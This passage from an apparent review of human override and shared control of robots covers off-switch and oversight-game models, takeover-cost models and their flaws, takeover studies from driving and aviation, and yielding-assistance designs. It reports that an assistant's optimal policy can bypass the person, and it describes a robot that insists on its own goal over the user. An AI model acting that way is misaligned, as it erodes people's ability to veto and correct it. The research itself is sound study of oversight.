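If the assistant always asks, without saying which code it has, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. This earns 1 on average. Running old code without asking, and asking only about new code, earns more: (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore bypasses her on old code, even though she reasons perfectly, because she doesn't know which code the assistant has. If it could tell her, she could refuse both harmful combinations, and the average would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

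Garber and colleagues proved that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision alone without loss. When neither side does, giving the person more facts or letting the two sides exchange a limited message never lowers the best result they can achieve together, but the assistant's best policy may then be to ask less often. A better display may therefore improve a robot's performance without making it defer more. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a value-learning agent will shut down properly under several conditions, including that the agent knows what the person has observed.

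Similarly, a robot arm and its user each have information the other lacks. The arm's sensors may detect that a cup is slipping, while only the user knows whether she wants that cup. If the arm asks whether to continue without reporting the slip, she can't give a well-informed answer. This may be why most of the museum visitors asked the robot what was happening before they told it what to do.

These models cover a single decision. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps, and includes the off-switch game as a special case. Its agent has reason to ask because of the rewards it has learned, even if it is certain about what the person wants.

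### The cost of changing who is in control

A veto in the off-switch game requires no effort and takes effect at once, but taking over a moving robot takes effort and may fail. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models both the effort and the possible failure. In its model, the person and the software have the same objective, to keep the total cost low, and only one of them controls the robot at a time.

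Suppose the robot is in control. S is the saving if the person controls it from the next step on, h is her cost of taking over, such as the effort of shifting her attention, and a is the robot's cost of requesting a handover. If she tries to take over without a request from the robot, she succeeds with probability p. The attempt might fail because the interface is slow or the arbitration software rejects it. The table gives the cost of each choice compared with carrying on, so a negative number is a gain.

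| What they do | Added cost | With S = 10, h = 4, a = 2, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 0 |
| Robot requests a handover, person ignores it | a | 2 |
| Person tries to take over unasked | h − pS | −1 |
| Both agree on a handover | h + a − S | −4 |

An unrequested takeover is better than letting the robot continue when pS > h, where p is the probability that the takeover works, S is the saving if it does, and h is the burden of attempting it. If S is 10 and h is 4, p must exceed 0.4. The operator bears h whether or not the attempt works, so trying an unreliable override can be worse than leaving the robot alone, even if she would do the job better.

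An agreed handover always works, but the robot's request reduces the gain. The handover is better than carrying on when S is greater than h + a, and better than an unrequested takeover when (1 − p)S is greater than a. In the example, the handover is the best choice when p is below 0.8. At p = 0.9, an unrequested takeover gains 5, compared with 4 for the handover.

An unrequested takeover is the best choice only if S is at least h/p and at most a/(1 − p). Both can hold only if p is at least h/(h + a), about 0.67 here. If the robot's requests became less burdensome, this threshold would rise and the user would have less reason to take over unasked. But the result depends on the robot detecting when the person would do better. An arm that reaches for the wrong cup without detecting its error won't request a handover, and that is when the user most needs an override.

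#### An error in the switching rule

The decision rule in Banik and Hovakimyan's theorem does not always select the row of the table with the lowest loss. It prescribes carrying on in one case, an unrequested takeover in another, and a handover in all others. The proof compares carrying on with a takeover and a takeover with a handover, but never carrying on with a handover. *Flip Co-op*, an earlier version (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025), omits the same comparison.

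The layout makes it hard to tell whether the condition (1 − p)S ≤ a applies to carrying on or to a takeover, but the rule fails either way. Suppose the condition applies to carrying on, with a saving of S = 10, a human cost of 20, a robot cost of a = 1 and p = 0.1. Then (1 − p)S is 9, which rules out carrying on, and pS is 1, which is too little for a takeover. The only option left is a handover, which costs 21 to save 10.

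If the condition belongs to the takeover, as the accompanying cost formula suggests, the robot carries on whenever pS is less than h and so misses good handovers. With S = 10, h = 4, a = 2 and p = 0.3, for example, it would carry on although a handover would gain 4. Calculating every row and picking the lowest fixes this.

The meaning of p also changes between papers. In *Flip-Team* it is the chance that an attempt succeeds, but in the paper by the same researchers that introduced override propensity, it is the chance that the person steps in at all. Under the second definition, the penalty for trying, h, should apply only when she tries. The comparison is then between pS and ph, so p cancels out and taking over is worthwhile whenever S is greater than h. The requirement that p exceed 0.4 therefore makes sense only when p is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

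This affects their practical advice. They estimate override propensity as the share of past opportunities in which the person intervened, so 12 interventions in 40 opportunities would give 0.3. When the estimate is below the threshold, they sensibly suggest alerting the person or making it easier to take over. When it stays above the threshold, they suggest that the person may be intervening too much and that designers could build her trust. But frequent interventions can also mean that the robot is often wrong.

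#### The simulations

In their paper on override propensity, Banik and Hovakimyan simulated a drone descending to a target height in 30 steps of 0.1 seconds each. The simulated person corrected errors faster than the autopilot but at a higher cost. Banik and Hovakimyan set p at 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next 13 and 0.4 for the rest, and averaged the costs over 1,000 runs.

| Strategy | Total cost | Changes of control | Time under human control |
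|---|---|---|---|
| Switching by the model's rule | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Person throughout | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Autopilot throughout | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Person whenever the error exceeds a limit | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

The model's rule had a cost 6 percent lower than leaving the person in control and 11 percent lower than leaving the autopilot in control. The paper's conclusion instead gives reductions of 35 and 47 percent. Switching on error alone performed worst. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary changes of control, but this strategy made about half as many changes as the model's rule. Failed attempts to change control may be part of the reason, since the model's cost includes them and a count of completed changes would not.

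The result for the early part of the descent is also puzzling. The switching costs were in the ratio 0.3 for the person to 0.2 for the robot, so an unrequested takeover could be the best choice only if p was at least 0.6. In the first nine steps p was only 0.3, yet the reported best policy had the person trying to take over during the early and middle parts of the descent.

In a simpler *Flip-Team* simulation, the threshold was 0.636, but unrequested takeovers became worthwhile only when p reached about 0.68. At a p of 0.9, they were the best choice in 32 of 40 steps. In another simulation, of a car keeping to its lane, switching lowered an upper bound on the cost by about 19 percent compared with the autopilot alone, but by only about 1 percent compared with the person alone. Unrequested takeovers can't explain this gain, because p was 0.6 and would have had to be at least two-thirds for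 them to be worthwhile.

No real person took part in any of these simulations. The drone's descent lasts three seconds, which is hardly long enough for someone to notice a problem, take over and hand control back.

### What the models leave out

None of these models assigns any value to control itself. One could add a term, k, for how much the person values being in control, so that a takeover is worthwhile when p(S + k) is greater than h. With S = 2 and h = 4, taking over is never worthwhile if k is 0, but if k is 5 it is worthwhile whenever p exceeds 0.57. Such a term might describe the three users in the study by Belsare and colleagues who chose teleoperation even when the assistance had perfect information. But it could also justify almost any choice after the fact, so researchers would have to measure it separately, for example by asking how much slower a robot people would accept to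 keep control.

The basic models also treat the person's error rate and the effort of taking over as fixed, although both probably rise as she gets tired. Suppose a user errs 5 percent of the time in the morning and 15 percent by evening. When the arm is 90 percent confident, waiting for her is worth 8.5 in the morning and 7.5 in the evening, compared with 8 for acting at once. Under the model, the arm would therefore stop consulting her in the evening, when she may also be least able to notice its mistakes.

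Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that repeated requests for approval can burden people, and that passing a decision to a person doesn't work if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it. They point to older models of transferring control that account for delays and coordination overhead. A robot that asked for approval only on high-stakes decisions might preserve the user's veto without wearing them out.

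Disagreement about the goal is harder to add. The off-switch game counts a decision as an error if it goes against the person's interests, but a real robot can only estimate those interests. If a user reaches for the bottle that the software rates as worse, and the software records her choice as an error, it will raise its estimate of her error rate and have more reason to overrule her next time. Mirsky and colleagues note that people can legitimately rank values differently, so disagreement need not mean that anyone is wrong.

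*Flip Co-op* allows for goals that partly differ. Banik and Hovakimyan give the person and the robot separate costs and look for a single function that reflects both sides' incentives. They suggest that mismatched goals may cause a p below 1, and they set p to 1 in this version. The method finds a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own. The designer must already know the person's costs, including how much she wants that particular bottle.

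## How well people take over, in tests and in real use

The formal models require estimates of how likely a takeover is to work and how often people make mistakes. Experiments and records of use provide rough estimates of both. An override protects a user only if she notices the problem, understands it and acts in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that combine learned software with physical action, adds that she needs the authority to intervene.

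### Losing practice and awareness

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, set out the main problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. But an operator who seldom runs the process by hand gets out of practice, and automation tends to fail in unusual conditions, when the work requires more skill.

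Monitoring an automated system doesn't make up for lost practice in controlling it. People are bad at keeping watch when little happens, and good automation can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training, and that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most because they take over so rarely.

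Switching off the assistance for easy tasks may slow a user down that day, but it keeps them in practice for when the software fails. Completion times don't measure this benefit of disuse. In the three-week trial of the UCF-MANUS arm, manual users became much faster, while the autonomous group got no such practice. The benefit doesn't extend to people who could never do the task by joystick.

Passive monitoring also reduces situation awareness, or knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with an expert system that did different amounts of the work. When the system failed, people with low awareness took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris attribute the loss of awareness mainly to the change from active to passive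 processing of information.

#### Routine work and failures

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments of this kind in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked the versions of the automation in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated the rank correlation between that order and each result. This correlation is +1 if the result rises with every step up in automation and −1 if it falls with every step.

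| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to make routine work better and easier, but recovery from a failure worse. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment alone, the degree of automation had a correlation of −0.84 with both performance after the failure and awareness. However, the results behind the averages varied a lot. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, four found no effect, and two others found that awareness rose with automation.

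The method was also coarse. Onnasch and colleagues counted a difference only if it was statistically significant, so a small experiment with a real effect could count as showing none. The correlations measure how consistently people became worse, but not by how much.

Onnasch and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery from failures is a serious concern. They base this on the six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. In these experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. For a robot arm, following this advice might mean that the software highlights the cups it could grasp and the user picks one.

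The advice is plausible, but the −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Judging by the individual results, only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure (with correlations of −0.82 and −1), which is too few to show where the danger begins.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that it also matters which part of the work people give up. When the computer carried out the actions in their simulated control task, people gained most under normal conditions but recovered worse from a failure. The overall amount of automation had almost no correlation with recovery (0.025). If the result holds for robots, a user who only approves the arm's plans may still be poorly prepared to steer it.

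Evidence from robot arms is consistent with this, though it covers awareness and not recovery. Li, Wickens and colleagues studied simulated control of a robotic arm in routine and abnormal situations. The meta-analysis includes a then-unpublished study by the same four researchers, which appears to be this one. With each increase in automation, routine performance improved, while workload and awareness fell.

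Partial automation doesn't always have these effects in cars. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found drivers glanced away from the road much more often, while others found workload much like that of manual driving.

### How quickly drivers respond

Research on cars has by far the most data on how long people take to resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Take-over time was the time from a request or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average over 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

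In 2.72 seconds, a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 76 metres. A powered wheelchair at a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second would travel 3.8 metres, and a robot arm moving at 0.25 metres a second would travel 68 centimetres. The arm could knock over a cup or reach someone's face well before an average driver would have responded. These distances are only illustrative, because a robot's user may be watching more closely than a driver who is reading, or may need longer to operate the controls.

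Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, which gives better evidence of what causes delay.

| Comparison | Difference in average response time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| A long time available, compared with a short time | +1.35 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
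| A request to take over, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| A request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one only | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each. The gain from a single earlier takeover suggests a brief drill with a new robot could be worthwhile, though the studies don't show how long the gain lasts.

A long response time can be a sensible choice, and giving drivers more time can make them safer even if they respond more slowly. In an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds available, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. The 19.79-second average comes from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so, since drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or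 adjust their seat first.

In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a slide presentation of the results, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages and that collisions come from such outliers. Average times and their spread rose together, with a correlation of 0.82. In the countdown experiment the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds, so some drivers probably took half a minute. The meta-analysis also measured the speed of takeovers and not their quality, as Martens and Zhang point out, so a driver who grabs the wheel in one second and swerves into the next lane counts as fast.

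The biggest limitation for override is that drivers received a request in 486 of the 520 conditions, so most were handovers rather than takeovers. In the other 34, drivers had to respond to an event such as an obstacle. A stationary car in the lane is also much easier to recognise than a robot arm reaching for the wrong one of two cups.

### Takeover tests with robots

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested when people step in without being asked. Its 27 participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. The simulator used the autonomy software and operator screen of a team that had entered an underground robot competition. In each tunnel, the robot eventually got stuck or failed to enter a passage. Participants could help it once, by placing waypoints on the map for it to follow.

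The researchers recorded the robot's movements in advance, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. They compared each person's timing with a reference point, the moment the robot had been stuck for ten seconds. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who stepped in closer to the reference point. Novices reacted to visible signs, such as the robot stalling, coming close to a wall or returning to places it had already been. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people who knew the robot gave it more time to solve the problem itself.

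Earlier intervention isn't necessarily better. A novice who steps in before an expert would has done unnecessary work if the robot would have freed itself, but has made the better choice if it was about to tip over on a slope. Operators whose robots often recover from small difficulties may also learn to wait, which is reasonable unless the difficulty turns out to be serious.

The difference between groups is less certain than it appears from the study's statistics, because each person supplied four interventions and the degrees of freedom match a test that treats all 108 as independent. After allowing for the other factors, the tunnel accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in timing and expertise for 10 percent, so people's timing in one situation may be a poor guide to their timing in another.

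The participants knew trouble was likely and had nothing else to do, so the experiment didn't test whether people notice a fault after an hour of uneventful monitoring. It also ended as soon as they placed a waypoint, and nobody had to rescue the robot by hand.

Other experiments test later steps. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) showed 400 people videos of a simulated drone that got into difficulty and requested help. They had seven seconds to click on one of six courses of action. This task tests whether people can understand a problem and choose a response in time, and it requires no flying skill.

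In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), 20 people worked in pairs with a robotic nursing assistant, one beside it and the other at a distance. When the robot failed, software assigned the problem to one of them, who had to pause another task to help. Pairs resolved significantly more failures within the time limit when the software adapted its choice of helper. A home user often has no second person to help, and so may respond more slowly when interrupted at a bad moment.

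*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) tested whether an operator could do the work by hand after a bolt-driving robot failed. The operator steered with a device that transmits contact forces to the hand, and a display showed how tight the bolt was. The operator succeeded in 95 percent of attempts and failed once, which implies 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in four. In the failed attempt, the robot's arm collided with itself and the operator didn't notice, despite being prepared and steering throughout.

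None of these robot experiments covers the whole sequence of long monitoring, an unannounced fault and manual recovery. Participants would probably succeed less often if they had to go through all three.

### Two mistakes by robot operators

Two cases from robotics research show operators choosing the wrong mode in opposite ways. In the first, at a robot rescue competition in 2002, a robot would not move forward, so its operator switched to manual control and drove it through a sheet of Plexiglas. The original account is in *Beyond Usability Evaluation* (Yanco, Drury and Scholtz, 2004), a study of how people interacted with four robot systems at the event.

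The operator had full authority and a working manual mode, and used both in time. What was missing was the reason the robot had stopped. Plexiglas is transparent, so a camera picture may have shown a clear path while another sensor detected the sheet. From the operator's position, a robot that refuses to cross open floor looks broken. A stronger override would not have helped, but a message that something was blocking the way might have. (Displays of this kind belong with the design trials.)

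In the second case, described in the 2009 paper on trustworthy robots by Desai and colleagues, an expert operator left a robot in autonomous mode although it was failing. Expertise can make people better at taking over without making them decide to do it sooner. The experienced participants in the tunnel experiment also waited longer than the novices, though in that experiment the delay may have been sensible.

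These cases are anecdotes, and researchers may remember them because they were striking. But Holly Yanco, who worked on both papers, reported similar problems across three years of studies of rescue robots and robotic wheelchairs. According to a summary of her research award on Grantome, a database of grants, users did not switch modes effectively, lacked awareness of the situation and were unable to intervene after the robot had run autonomously for a long time. The problems recurred, but the summary gives no rates, so it is unclear how common they were.

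### Two aircraft systems that act against the pilot

Aviation accident investigations document failed overrides in much more detail than robotics sources do. The best-known recent case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The original version relied on one sensor at a time, and each activation could move the tail up to 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds.

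On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, a faulty sensor kept triggering MCAS, software that pushes the plane's nose down. Pilots could reverse this with a switch on the control wheel, but the software could start again five seconds after they released it. According to the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (2019), the captain repeatedly countered MCAS, then passed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

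The pilots had a complete override in two switches on the central console, which would have cut power to the motor that moved the tail. The day before, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, used those switches with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. The crew of Flight 610 did not use them. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the faulty sensor set off several other warnings at once. Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS, although it stopped other automatic nose-down movements of the tail on the 737.

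Boeing's safety assessment depended on pilots responding quickly. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. In one of Boeing's simulator tests, a test pilot took more than ten seconds. The drivers' average of 2.72 seconds is not a fair comparison, because most of them knew they had to take over and already knew how.

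The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, shows that finding the right switch may not be enough. The preliminary report by Ethiopian investigators records that the crew cut the power and then could not move the tail by hand, which the override depended on. At high speed, the force of the air on the tail can make the hand wheel too hard to turn. The flight data indicate that the crew restored power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

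In the terms of the *Flip-Team* model, the chance that a takeover attempt would succeed fell during the flight, from reasonably good for a crew who recognised the fault early and could still control the aircraft to very poor half a minute before impact. A single fixed probability would not show this change. The redesigned software compares two sensors, acts only once per event and cannot push harder than the pilots can counter with the control column.

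The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System also takes control from the pilot, with much better results. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control. The US Air Force began installing it in 2014, and its developers credit it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a trainee lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

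The system had to act on its own because an unconscious pilot can't use an override, but a conscious pilot can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick. The designers made the system wait until the last moment so that it would not interfere with deliberate low flying. Fighter pilots would have had good reason to turn off a system that kept pulling them away from their targets, much as people turn off alarms that often go off falsely.

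| | Original 737 MAX software | F-16 collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A high reading from one sensor | A predicted collision with the ground |
| How long it acts | Repeatedly, while the reading stays high | Briefly, and then it returns control |
| How pilots stop it for good or cancel it | Two console switches, then a hand wheel | A switch on the control stick |
| What pilots knew about it | Nothing from the original manual | Its purpose and how to cancel it |

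The pilot's goal is unusually easy for the F-16 system to infer, since almost no pilot wants to hit the ground. The comparison therefore does not support giving either machines or people final control in general. An assistive robot could use a similar rule to avoid hitting its user's face, but it could not safely use one to decide which cup the user wants.

### Records of interventions and abandonment

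Records from everyday use avoid some weaknesses of experiments, because people are pursuing their own goals and nobody has told them to expect a fault. But public data on assistive and home robots are scarce, and the best figures come from related fields.

Surgical robots offer a clear disuse option because the team can abandon the robot and finish the operation by conventional means. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) analysed 10,624 reports made to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013. The team switched to a non-robotic technique in 7.3 percent of the reported events and restarted the system in 3.1 percent. These are shares of adverse events, not of all operations, so they don't measure how often surgeons give up on the robot. Surgeons also steer most of these robots throughout the operation, so switching is more a response to a broken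 tool than a rejection of its autonomy.

Abandonment has been studied for longer in simpler equipment. In a 1993 survey of 227 adults with disabilities, Phillips and Zhao found that people had completely abandoned 29.3 percent of their assistive devices and were most likely to abandon mobility aids. Abandonment was associated with poor performance, changes in the user's needs, devices that were easy to obtain, and suppliers who had not considered the user's opinion. Some of it was clearly sensible, such as when a person's condition had changed. The survey is old and did not cover autonomous robots, but it suggests that a robot's logs will miss an important group, the people who have stopped using it.

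Companies also use remote staff to help robots. When 1X began taking orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have employees operate the robot remotely for chores it had not learned. This would put an outsider in control of the owner's robot and raise the privacy concerns that respondents to the household survey described. An owner who refuses a remote session to protect their privacy may look the same in the records as one who did not need help.

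In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, then head of the robotaxi company Cruise, said that remote staff assisted its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time. *The New York Times* had reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Both figures could describe the same fleet, although the second sounds much worse. Vogt added that cars often requested help before it was clear they needed it, and that many resolved the problem before anyone looked. A count of requests therefore overstates how often a car depended on a person.

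The number of takeovers depends on how long each one lasts. *AURA* (2026), a study of shared autonomy for navigation in cities, used a pseudo-simulation to calculate takeovers in 29 difficult scenarios. When the researchers assumed longer takeovers, these became less frequent because potential problems arose while the person was already in control, but the time under human control rose.

Suppose a robot needs correction at 10, 11 and 12 seconds into a trip. If each takeover lasts 0.2 seconds, the log records three takeovers and 0.6 seconds of human control. If the person instead keeps control for three seconds from the first correction, the log records one takeover and three seconds of human control. The robot has made the same mistakes in both cases. A manufacturer that reported only the number of takeovers could make its robot look better by having staff keep control for longer.

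#### Unnecessary overrides and avoided harms

Records of overrides, like records of disuse, don't show what would have happened otherwise. Suppose users intervene 50 times in 1,000 hours and the robot has two collisions. Without the interventions, it might have had 52 collisions, if each intervention prevented one, or none, if all the interventions were unnecessary and two of them caused the collisions.

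If interventions fall from 50 to 20 over time, the robot may have improved, users may have stopped watching it closely, or they may have learned to avoid the tasks it does badly. Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed Tesla drivers, some of whom had switched off the automation to avert an accident. A log could record this in the same way as switching it off out of boredom. Asking people for their reasons helps, but they can't be certain that an accident would have followed.

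The F-16 system is a rare case in which the avoided harm is fairly clear, because physics determines where a diving aircraft with an unconscious pilot will go. It is much harder to say what a robot arm would have done two seconds later, because its software might have revised its estimate of the user's goal.

Researchers can estimate what would have happened without an intervention by running the robot without it. Jiang and colleagues continued their simulation after each intervention and compared the area the robot explored with what it would have covered on its own. They also describe a 2022 study by Robinson and colleagues that compared human-robot teams with fully autonomous ones in real search-and-rescue missions. Operators helped by redirecting robots to cover more ground or get through difficult terrain, but some of their interventions were unnecessary or made things worse. All the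 operators were experts, so the study can't show how often ordinary users would do the same.

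## Designs that keep the user in charge at low cost

People sometimes override a robot that would have succeeded without help, and sometimes step in too late to help. Designers can reduce the consequences of both mistakes. Some designs let the user overrule the robot by pushing a joystick. Others let the user make decisions before the task starts, or use each override to reduce the need for later ones.

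### Assistance that yields to a push

Under confidence-based blending, a push on the joystick reduces the robot's share of control (α) only if it lowers the software's confidence in its prediction of the user's goal. *SAPS* responds to the push directly, without predicting the goal. It combines joystick commands with those of a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

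The robot has full control while the user leaves the joystick alone. When she pushes it, one of three rules sets α. Takeover drops α to 0, and equal blending sets it to 0.5. The third rule uses the angle θ between her command and the robot's:

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 cos θ))

The user's input makes up more than 99 percent of the blend when she pushes directly against the robot, half when she pushes at right angles to it, and only about 5 percent when she pushes 60 degrees away from the robot's direction. She therefore has to exaggerate a moderate correction for it to have much effect. Blending can also cause collisions if the user steers to one side of an obstacle and the robot steers to the other.

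Fourteen able-bodied people tried the rules in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup.

| Control | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Time the user was steering the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 34.5% | 100% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 45.4% |
| Angle rule | 75.0% | 67.2% | 43.0% |
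| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 44.3% |

On the real arm, people and the robot did far better together than either did alone, although the robot rarely succeeded by itself. Takeover, which is the simplest of the three rules and gives the user the most authority, had the highest success rate on the real arm. In simulation, equal blending was no better than teleoperation, probably because one task required users to push against the robot for a long time.

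The benefit is smaller when the robot is already good at the task. In a simulated kitchen, the model completed 91.3 percent of subtasks alone and 94.9 percent with an expert's help on about 14 percent of the steps.

None of the 13 people ranked teleoperation first on the real arm, but a man with quadriplegia who tested the system at home did. His success rate on the real arm was the same with and without assistance, and assistance cut his task times by 15.5 percent. Yet he rated his workload at 27.5 out of 100 for teleoperation and between 36.7 and 44.2 for the three assisted methods. He was very experienced with robot arms and had no training with the assistance, so practice might have changed his mind. He still had a reasonable case for leaving the assistance off, and a rule that makes the robot yield to every push would not let him do that, because the robot resumes whenever he lets go.

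#### When the assistance pulls the wrong way

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested whether people could overcome assistance that was always wrong. They set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to pick up one of two cups of sweets. The software pulled the arm towards three empty points around the cups. Each of the 30 participants made four attempts with α at 0.5, and the researchers then adjusted the difficulty to suit their results. The published totals imply these successes for each group:

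| Group | First four attempts | Change | Next four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 people with 0 or 1 success | 9 of 64 | α down to 0.2, arm at half speed | 61 of 64 |
| 9 people with 2 successes | 18 of 36 | None | 16 of 36 |
| 5 people with 3 successes | 15 of 20 | α up to 0.8, arm 50% faster | 10 of 20 |

The success rate of the people who had struggled most rose from 14 percent to 95 percent. Practice probably explains little of this, since those who kept the original setting did no better the second time. But the researchers changed both the blend and the speed, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. A slower arm gives the user more time to correct it, which may matter as much as the user's share of the command.

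Even with α at 0.8, people succeeded half the time. Some found positions where the arm would hover with little steering, and started the descent from there. This is impressive, but a user shouldn't have to work out the quirks of faulty software to get a cup. The task was also simple, and the only loss from a failed attempt was sweets.

#### Forces that a person can overpower

Assistance can also take the form of a virtual fixture, a force, usually in a hand controller, that pulls the user towards a path or keeps her out of a region. Stiff fixtures improve precision, but they resist a user who leaves the path on purpose. *SoftNash* (Inui and Ryu, 2025) adds a softness setting, τ, which penalises the robot for pushing differently from the user.

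In a one-dimensional version, suppose a stiff fixture would push right with a force of 10 while the user's command is 4 to the left. If the robot's other costs have a combined weight of 2, its force to the right is

(2 × 10 − τ × 4) / (2 + τ)

At τ = 0 the fixture pushes right with its full force of 10. At τ = 2 the force falls to 3, and at τ = 8 the fixture pushes left with a force of 1.2, in the direction the user wants to go. In this simple case the force is a weighted average of what the robot and the user want, although Inui and Ryu distinguish their method from blending.

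Twelve people used a hand controller to follow a moving target for a minute under each of eight settings. With τ between about 1 and 3, the gentler fixture let them track the target about as accurately as a conventional stiff one, with less conflict with the controller, a lower workload and a stronger sense of agency. With τ at 5 and above, accuracy approached the level without assistance. The experiment doesn't show how easily people could escape a fixture that was wrong, because the fixture always pulled towards the target they had been told to follow.

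In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), drivers felt less understood by the car's automation when its force on the steering wheel conflicted with theirs. They also often linked resistance to their steering with a loss of control.

A controller in *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) shifts authority to the driver when the driver and the automation steer against each other. It multiplies the driver's steering angle by the automation's and adds up the products over a short recent period. If the two have mostly steered the same way, the total is positive and the automation gets more authority. If they have mostly steered in opposite directions, the total is negative and the driver gets more.

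This rule can be slow to respond. If the driver and the automation steer equally hard, in the same direction for the first 0.7 seconds of a one-second period and in opposite directions for the last 0.3, the total is still positive at the end. The rule also counts a driver who wants to swerve much harder than the automation as cooperating, because both are steering the same way.

Some systems resist the user's input. At full assistance, the driving instructor in *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) applies a force meant to cancel the pupil's steering, and this force fades as the assistance level drops from 100 to 60. This may be a sensible way to teach racing, but on an assistive robot it would remove the override, because pushing harder would only meet more resistance.

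### Robots that estimate whether a user will give way

Yielding assistance defers to every push from the user. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, by Nikolaidis and colleagues, describes a robot that first tries to change the user's mind. In its example, the user steers towards the worse of two bottles. The robot starts to move in a way that reveals its own preference and monitors the joystick input. It continues to the better bottle if the user begins to follow, and gives way if she keeps pushing towards hers.

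The model gives each user an adaptability, the probability that she switches to the robot's goal at each step once she recognises it. The robot estimates this from her joystick movements and is penalised for each step on which she and the robot disagree. The penalty is essential because the joystick in this system doesn't move the arm directly. A robot rewarded only for task performance would always take the better bottle, regardless of her input.

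Suppose the better bottle is worth 5 points more, the trip takes ten steps, and each step of disagreement subtracts 1 point. A robot that insists for the whole trip loses (1 − (1 − a)^10)/a points on average, where a is the user's adaptability.

| Adaptability | Expected cost of insisting | Best choice for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Give way |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | Give way |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | Insist |
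| 0.5 | 2.0 | Insist |

*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports an experiment with 51 people and a real robot arm. Teams performed significantly better with this method than with a robot that followed each user's preference. Many users adapted to the robot, and trust ratings were comparable under the two methods.

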